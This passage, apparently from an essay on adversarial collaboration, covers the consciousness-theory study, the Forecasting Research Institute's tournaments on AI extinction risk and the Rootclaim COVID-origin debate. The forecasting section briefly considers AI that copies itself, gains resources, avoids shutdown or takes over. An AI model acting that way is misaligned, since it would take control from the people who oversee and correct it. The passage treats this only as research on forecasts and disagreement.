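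Arslan objects that the evidence for the threshold is thin. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers took the figure of $100,000 from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. They split the data at that point and fitted a separate line to each part, without requiring the lines to meet. For the unhappiest 15%, the fitted lines imply a jump in happiness at $100,000, which is inconsistent with a gradual rise that levels off.

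The objection does not change the average relationship between income and happiness, but it matters for anyone relying on the agreement. Each original author kept a version of his earlier finding, so neither had much reason to attack the compromise, and an outsider questioned it instead. A judge should therefore check the parts of a joint conclusion that suit both sides at least as carefully as the rest.

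Kahneman reached a more limited agreement with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired expert intuition. They spent six or seven years on a joint paper and agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, but Klein still admired such intuition and Kahneman still distrusted it. Kahneman thought the remaining difference was partly a matter of taste, because Klein was most amused when bureaucratic rules led to stupid mistakes, while he was most amused when smug experts were wrong.

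### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) used the method on a much larger scale. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed, holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Its supporters think the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain.

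Supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed on the predictions and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* four months before the group announced its results. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image faced forward, left or right, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The participants watched for particular targets, which let the researchers separate brain activity related to seeing an image from activity related to the task. Scanners measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and the magnetic fields produced by the brains of another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy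 patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the two groups in scanners, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

The theories made different predictions about three things. The table gives the main results for the part of the brain that each theory emphasises.

| Prediction | Integrated information theory (back of the brain) | Global workspace theory (front of the brain) |
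|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | It revealed both the type of image and the direction it faced | It revealed the type of image, but hardly ever the direction |
| How long activity lasts | Activity lasted as long as the image at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about direction faded within about 0.5 seconds | There was a burst when the image appeared, but the planned analysis found no electrode, out of 655, with the predicted second burst when it disappeared |
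| Which areas synchronise | There was no sustained synchrony with early visual areas | There was none on the planned measure, but some on an exploratory one |

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a program to guess from brain activity what a person was looking at. It could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using electrodes at the front. Guessing at random would give 50%. Only the electrodes at the back allowed it to tell which way a face was turned.

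Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct problem for integrated information theory, and the missing second burst the most serious problem for workspace theory. When an image disappears, the person experiences a blank screen instead, so the workspace should update. The equipment probably didn't miss the burst, because it detected responses to disappearing images in visual areas and strong responses at the front of the brain when the same images appeared.

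### How the two sides answered

In the published discussion, the neutral researchers comment first, followed by each side. The neutral researchers gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously, and he was partly right.

Supporters of integrated information theory accepted that the results had not confirmed their prediction about synchrony, but said the study supported their broader claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, or that there were too few electrodes to detect it. The second explanation has some merit, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. They also objected that the final analysis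 included electrodes the original plan would have left out, but Ferrante and colleagues report similar results with a stricter selection.

A response from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, emphasises the predictions that succeeded, including the burst when an image appears, even if it is irrelevant to the task. It adds that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every image was clearly visible. That is a fair point about how much of the theory the study tested, but the theory's supporters knew the images would be visible when they endorsed the design, and the objection doesn't explain why the second burst was missing.

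The argument outside the collaboration was much angrier. According to The New York Times (2025), Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, judged in July 2023 that the project did not meaningfully test either theory. In September, Lau and others posted an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that 124 scholars signed the letter, which caused an uproar among consciousness researchers.

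The letter's signatories objected that the theory might imply that even plants are conscious. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they say the pseudoscience label should apply until researchers can test the whole theory, not only "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and other members of the group (2025) went further and argued that its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

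Ferrante and colleagues concede part of this criticism. They tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, and a theorist could revise those claims while keeping the mathematical core of the theory. But they say workspace theory has the same limitation, so it alone can't justify calling only one of the two theories pseudoscience.

Other theories also make some of the same predictions. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argue that an experiment like this therefore tests a whole class of theories at once. If three theories predict activity at the front of the brain and it does not appear, the result counts against all three and can't show which of them is best. Lau told The New York Times that the results did not seem to have affected the theories at all.

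Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, had more modest expectations. He told the newspaper that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Readers can learn from the results where each theory failed, even though supporters of both still defend them. Some of those supporters have kept working together. Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026). It sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from parts of the brain that are hard to reach in people.

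### What participants say about changing their minds

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 such projects. Twenty-nine replied, representing 13 projects. Three had been arbiters, and most of the others had been on one of the opposing sides.

When Isch and colleagues asked whether the project had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% (roughly ten people) reported some change, 24% (roughly seven) reported none, and 41% (roughly twelve) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of the complicated answers described modest convergence. One person said that each theory had "evolved a bit", and another that the studies had shown when each side's intuition was correct.

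Five people who answered the survey complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side more than their own. If these projects often had clear winners and participants judged the results fairly, some of the losers should have said so. Isch and colleagues suggest that there may have been few clear winners, that people whose theories did badly may have been less likely to respond, or that participants may still have favoured their own side when interpreting the results.

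The arbiters, who had less at stake, supported the first explanation. They said that both sides usually turned out to be partly right. One who had overseen several projects reported never having seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that "the results so far have not warranted that", because both sides had probably been exaggerating beforehand. Isch and colleagues, however, say it is unclear whether inconclusive results justify so little change. The survey included only three arbiters, too few to settle the question.

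The survey also relies on what people remember and choose to report, since nobody measured their beliefs before and after the projects. Everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one, so the survey leaves out the people most likely to have had a bad experience. Tetlock and Clark have also taken part in adversarial collaborations and have long recommended the method.

Participants were otherwise positive. Most said the project was harder than their usual research but produced better work, and nobody said the work was worse. Conflicts were rare and mostly minor. Twenty-seven would take part again, nine of them only under certain conditions, such as being able to choose their opponent carefully. Participants recommended written agreements at the start, a neutral arbiter, and junior colleagues who were less attached to either theory.

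The arbiters had also seen which methods each team would have chosen on its own. They thought the teams could easily have produced confident but contradictory results. A reader of two separate papers would see the contradiction, but not all the choices that led to it.

### When the sides agree on the numbers

One recent project shows how rival scientists can accept every result and still disagree. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, asked whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, the two groups are about equally rigid, or people at both extremes are the most rigid. The team, which included supporters of all three views, listed 44 ways that researchers had measured rigidity. The only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see new evidence.

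Two studies with 6,181 Americans found very small political differences in how much people changed their beliefs. On a scale from −100 to 100, people whose self-described politics were one standard deviation more conservative changed their beliefs by about 0.6 to 1 point less, and people who were one standard deviation more extreme changed theirs by about 1 to 1.5 points less. All the researchers accepted these figures, but they wrote that some scholars would see reasonably strong support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, while others would see equally strong support for the view that the two sides are about as rigid as each other.

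The team chose not to decide in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, partly because earlier research offered no clear benchmark. The sides could therefore still disagree about whether a tiny difference counted, much as economists can agree on an elasticity but disagree about whether it is small. Setting a minimum size beforehand would probably have made the result easier to interpret, if the team could have agreed on one.

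Repeated collaboration may bring theories closer together even if nobody abandons their own. Researchers with three opposed theories of working memory, the small amount of information we can keep in mind at once, worked together for several years. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four of their joint experiments, which tested whether doing another task makes it harder to remember things. In a review of the project, *How Do Scientific Views Change?*, Cowan, Belletier and colleagues (2020) argue that senior researchers will not usually adopt an opponent's theory, but that the versions they defend become more alike because they all have to explain a growing body of evidence they accept. This is the participants' own assessment, but a study that only counted how many people switched sides would miss this kind of convergence.

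*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a case in which the two sides' confidence did converge. People who glance at a set of faces tend to overestimate how many belong to an ethnic minority. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the group is also a minority in their own community.

Large language models extracted the competing claims from the published debate, organised them, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The human researchers refined these into two experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. Participants overestimated more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in the participants' own communities. The two sides' levels of confidence in the key hypotheses were closer after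 they saw the results.

Mellers and colleagues did not compare their project with one that didn't use AI, so the models may have had little to do with the convergence. Their question was also much narrower than how the brain produces consciousness, and two experiments could answer it fairly directly.

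## Forecasters and specialists arguing about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has organised two long exchanges between people who disagree about whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, and recorded their probabilities before and after. Unlike rival scientists, who can often run an experiment to see whose predictions fail, these people have only arguments and early signs to go on.

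### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. The other 80 were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about short-run world events. The tournament had several rounds of revision, as a Delphi exercise does, but participants argued with each other directly on an online platform. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

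1. Participants gave their forecasts privately, with written reasons.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists, and could revise.
3. FRI merged the two kinds of team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants wrote more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to assess whether faster science is worth its dangers.

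FRI set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people can expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. A bonus in 2100 would not motivate people today, so on the long-run questions FRI rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and specialists would say. It also asked for their own beliefs without payment, and the headline figures come from those answers. To encourage persuasion, FRI had teammates vote for the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes.

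The median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 changed as follows.

| | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. All of the narrowing came from the specialists, while the superforecasters moved away from them. The specialists may not have been responding to the superforecasters at all. Karger points out that growing public attention to AI safety could have reassured them. Many more specialists than superforecasters dropped out, which makes changes over time hard to interpret. Avital Morris, writing with FRI, says that the organisers had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together, but that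 participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. In some, a specialist would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall. In others, one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked, and the other changed their forecast.

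Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Past impacts give some idea of how often such events happen, but AI has no comparable record. The groups were also fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive (2046 for the specialists and 2060 for the superforecasters). They differed much more on its effects. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

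All these figures may be less reliable than they look. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who initially put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. It then showed them the known probabilities of some rare events, and their median estimate fell to one in 30 million. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. At the time of Karger's interview, FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or specialists. If they are even a fraction as suggestible, the way FRI asked the question could affect their estimates more than four months of argument did.

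### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

Critics of the tournament said that participants had too many questions to answer and that some had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. FRI therefore ran a smaller adversarial collaboration on AI alone in April and May 2023. It first described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

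The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Each side estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

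Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error. The sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the six gave their opponents little credit for the change. Three said governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after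 humans appeared, one now thought AI more likely to take over without causing a catastrophe of the kind defined, and one gave no reason. The gap between the medians shrank by five points, but perhaps only one of the six had changed their mind about something that came up in the argument.

### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a smaller one.

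In one example, Alice gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She also gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates average 20%, as they must if she is consistent.

The measure uses entropy, a standard way to express how uncertain a probability p leaves someone:

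H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is H(0.20) = 0.2173. Once she knows whether AI can copy itself, it will on average be 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.2128. The value of information is the difference, 0.0045. An infallible oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173, so the self-copying question is worth about 2% as much to her. The typical concerned participant scored the group's leading cruxes about as high.

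The table shows median answers to five of the questions. FRI calculated each median separately, so the figures in a row don't average out exactly, unlike Alice's.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens, if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, 23% | 1% | 1%, 0.1% |
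| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6%, 32% | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28%, 17% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40%, 19% | 2% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20%, 24% | 20% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

The question about evaluators (METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body) was the best at bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would shrink the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to 21.5. A positive finding would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. But sceptics thought that finding so unlikely that they expected to learn very little from the question, which is why a dramatic warning sign can score poorly as a crux.

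Low starting estimates also limit how much a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already averages out to 0.1%. Expecting to move only a little is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness.

Both groups gave a high score to the question of whether people they trusted would change their own minds. This may be sensible, since those people would probably have a good reason. It also means that some of the most useful cruxes the participants found were about other people's opinions of AI, and those people would need some further reason to change their views.

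### Why they did not converge

The idea that some participants lacked facts or had never properly heard the other side's case explains the 2023 result poorly, because both groups could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used. A good summary doesn't prove deep understanding, though, and some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them. Karger sees no evidence that a thousand hours would have achieved what 50 to 100 did not. The explanation does have some support outside the two experiments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

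Another explanation is that the important cruxes resolve too slowly. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. When FRI asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. If the dispute is largely about timing, nothing that happens by 2030 can settle much of it. However, the thousand-year question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the near-agreement doesn't show that the groups differ only about timing.

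The FRI project also did not ask how people would react to several surprises together. Ten events that would each change a sceptic's view slightly might together change it a lot. In a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find more informative questions, and collected 75 of them. FRI also considered cruxes from that project in its 2023 study.

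The two groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If there are five such things, each with an independent 50% chance, all five happen about 3% of the time. The risk of extinction is then 3% if extinction requires all five, and 97% if survival does. Two people can therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the risk, because neither has shown which outcome should be the default.

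This disagreement resembles Newcomb's problem more than it resembles the minimum wage dispute, except that the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. Evidence could therefore in principle persuade them, even though argument had not.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation for the 2022 result, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no one will be able to embarrass them by showing that they were wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others would be. The overestimate is an error, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because people who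 sincerely think the danger is some way off would also be expected to forecast this way.

Finally, the way FRI chose its participants made convergence less likely, particularly in 2023. The sceptics had kept their forecasts below 1% through a tournament designed to persuade them, and FRI chose the concerned group for its opposing view. Anyone easy to persuade would probably have been in neither group. The 2022 tournament drew on a broader range of people, but they were still volunteers. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. We can learn a lot from these experiments about committed disputants, but rather little about how an undecided judge would respond to the same arguments.

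### Scoring the short-run forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts helped even though people who disagreed had not persuaded each other.

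Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

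The specialists were less wrong on all four questions, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against the superforecasters' 9.7%. This counts in their favour, but less than four independent successes would, because faster progress in language models lies behind all four results. Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may expect too much of the technologies they study, which in AI happened to bring them closer to the truth.

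The scores give little reason to think that whoever forecast AI progress better is also more reliable on extinction. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This was not very surprising, because participants who disagreed about the risk had often made similar short-run forecasts. If two people both expect an AI to get a certain exam score in 2024, the result can't show which of them is right about 2100. A good record on events that resolve within three years is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event decades away. The scores do undermine one argument for the sceptical side, which is that superforecasters deserve more trust because of their record. On these questions they had no clear advantage over the specialists, and on AI they did worse.

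### Arguments and events

Two prominent forecasts of AI progress became much shorter in November 2026, mainly because of progress the forecasters had observed. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already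 speeding up one laboratory's research.

The participants in the 2023 project had not expected mathematics to matter so much. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 seems to be the kind of event that their question about novel mathematical problems was meant to cover. Yet the median sceptic had said that such an event would put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant had said that it would slightly lower the risk. Patel and the AI Futures Project were revising when powerful AI would arrive, not how likely it was to be fatal, so their revisions don't contradict these answers. But people may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds, a possibility Karger allowed for in 2024. If so, the calculated value of a crux is only a rough guide.

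Events don't always lead people to agree either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel's November 27 discussion, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. The November update from AI Futures gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The questions are not identical, but the difference is large, and Erdil had access to the same public results as everyone else.

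## The $100,000 debate on the origin of COVID-19

The forecasters argued about AI risk without a judge, but two scientists judged a wager on the origin of COVID-19 that was decided in early 2024. They heard about 15 hours of argument on whether the virus reached people from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors first identified it. Both judges chose the same side, and the loser ended up more confident than before that he was right.

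### The wager and the judges

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with explicit Bayesian calculations. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Judges acceptable to both sides would decide any question that events could not settle. One conclusion, in Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020), was an 89% chance that the virus came from laboratory research and escaped by accident.

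Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet, although $100,000 was a large part of what he owned. He had once been neutral or slightly sympathetic to the lab-leak theory, but after studying it he was more than 90% sure it was false.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote the fullest account of the debate. He was not entirely an outsider, since he received $1,000 for holding the stakes.

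The two sides advertised for judges on a forum for the blog's readers. They agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a doctorate from Stanford and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with a doctorate from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

The debate took place in three video sessions. In each, the two sides presented arguments for an hour and a half, then answered questions from the judges and each other for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics. The judges spent most of their 100 hours outside the sessions, checking claims and writing their decisions, so they depended on the debaters much less than a judge in AI debate would.

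Alexander doubts that many disputes could attract judges this good. In this one, the stakes were high enough that neither side minded paying the fee, and many capable people were still undecided. Anyone undecided about whether the Earth is flat would be too odd to trust as a judge of that debate.

### The first cases

Miller's main argument was about the Huanan market, which sold wildlife, including raccoon dogs. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and about half of the next 40 had a connection to the market. Only about one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked there, so Miller thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if a virus that leaked from a laboratory miles away had first appeared among the market's workers.

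Wilf replied that doctors found market cases because they were looking for them. He argued that the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks before someone carried it into the market, which was crowded and badly ventilated. He cited a Mr Chen, who had no known link to the market and had reportedly fallen ill on December 8, three days before the first vendor. He also cited 92 suspicious illnesses from that autumn.

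Miller answered that officials had started looking for market connections only on December 30, too late to explain the pattern in the earliest cases. Chen had gone to hospital on December 8 with a dental problem and caught the virus about a week later. Investigators for the World Health Organization (WHO) had reviewed the 92 illnesses and judged that none was COVID-19. Cases doubled about every 3.5 days, so if the virus had started spreading a month earlier, there would have been about 256 times as many cases. Wilf objected that the virus might have spread more slowly at first, and that someone outside the market must still have infected Chen.

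Wilf's better argument was that later outbreaks in China, when the country had otherwise eliminated the virus, often began at seafood markets with no infected wildlife. If markets are just where the virus tends to surface, the Huanan cases are weak evidence about its origin. Miller replied that those markets had received contaminated goods, such as imported fish, so the outbreaks supported his view that something on sale had brought the virus in. Wilf pointed out that chilled food goes to many other places too. In a follow-up post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander noted that there had also been outbreaks in warehouses and on docks, where fewer people work. Miller answered the individual cases well, but neither side could measure how much more likely an outbreak is to start in a market than elsewhere.

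Miller and Deigin also disagreed about two early strains. All the known market patients had lineage B, although lineage A is closer to the related bat viruses. Deigin concluded that A came first and had spread somewhere else. Miller thought both strains had already existed in animals and reached people separately, with B arriving a few days earlier, which would explain why B always accounted for about two-thirds of cases. When Deigin cited viruses midway between the two, Miller attributed them to software that fills gaps in a genome with likely values. The software had produced both possible intermediates, and at most one could be real.

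### Twelve extra letters

The best evidence for a leak was the virus's furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein where a human enzyme can cut it, which helps the virus infect the airways. Deigin said that none of about 1,500 related viruses has one. At this site, the COVID-19 virus has twelve genetic letters in a row that its closest known relative lacks. In 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American colleagues applied for a grant, called DEFUSE, to collect bat viruses and add such sites to them.

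Miller replied that the application, which the funder had rejected, assigned the engineering to the University of North Carolina, and that the Wuhan institute's published lists contained no virus similar enough to start from. He also argued that no engineer would have chosen this site, because virologists would have expected it to work badly. The virus later evolved toward the standard version of the site. Insertions of this length occur in nature, including one of 15 letters in another human coronavirus.

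Deigin thought the institute could easily have had unpublished viruses and might have deliberately used an unusual site, for example to make the virus easier to track. Miller calculated that at its normal pace the institute would have collected about thirty new viruses since the application, and argued that it was unlikely to have found the right one among the thousands in bats.

After the debate, a freedom-of-information request produced drafts of the application. In one comment, the American side reassured the Chinese side that it would do some of the laboratory work, even though the text emphasised American work to please the funder. Supporters of the leak theory said this destroyed one of Miller's arguments. Miller said the comment referred to a different kind of work from that needed to make the virus.

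### One body of evidence, many totals

Rootclaim's 2020 analysis starts with odds based on how past outbreaks began, then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The table shows how the evidence changes the odds of an accidental escape of an engineered virus relative to an ordinary animal origin.

| Evidence | Effect on odds of a leak | Leak against animal origin |
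|---|---|---|
| Past outbreaks | Starting point | 1 to 111 |
| The outbreak began in Wuhan | × 20 | 1 to 6 |
| No natural source nearby, but early cases at the market | ÷ 2 | 1 to 11 |
| The virus resembles a mixture of two others | × 8 | 1 to 1.4 |
| Furin cleavage site | × 8 | 6 to 1 |
| Already well adapted to humans | × 2 | 11 to 1 |
| Lax procedures at the institute | × 2 | 23 to 1 |
| The institute seemed to distance itself from the virus | × 2 | 46 to 1 |
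| China's secretive response | × 1.5 | 69 to 1 |
| No whistleblower or record of the virus | ÷ 2.4 | 29 to 1 |

The final probability was 89% rather than 97% because Rootclaim also considered a bioweapon and a natural virus that infected researchers. In this version, the market evidence changes the odds by only a factor of 2 (third row). Replacing that with Miller's factor of 10,000 would change the odds from 29 to 1 for a leak to about 170 to 1 against.

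The main disagreement was still over how strongly the virus's first appearance at the market favored an animal origin. Wilf put the chance of it first appearing there at less than 3% if it came from an animal and at least 1% if it leaked from a lab. That makes the market at most three times likelier under an animal origin, and Wilf thought the absence of any infected animal weakened this evidence further. Alexander first put the factor at 10,000, then lowered it to 500. In a separate analysis, the economist Andrew Levin judged that the pattern of cases among vendors favored a leak by 12 to 1. Levin multiplied this by three other factors (2.3, 20 and 27) to get 14,900 to 1 for a leak.

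Astral Codex Ten lists the total odds that each of six people arrived at after taking part in the debate or following it. It gives them as powers of ten, which convert roughly to the ordinary odds below.

| Person | Role | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Disputant | 500 to 1 for a leak |
| Alexander | Blogger | 16 to 1 against |
| Daniel Filan | Viewer | 25 to 1 against |
| Van Treuren | Judge | 300 to 1 against |
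| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 against |
| Miller | Disputant | 500 billion billion to 1 against |

Miller's figure was a joke mocking Rootclaim. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a leak to show what the calculation would produce if it made no allowance for human error, and Miller replied with a similarly uncorrected figure. Alexander later apologised for printing Wilf's corrected numbers next to Miller's uncorrected ones.

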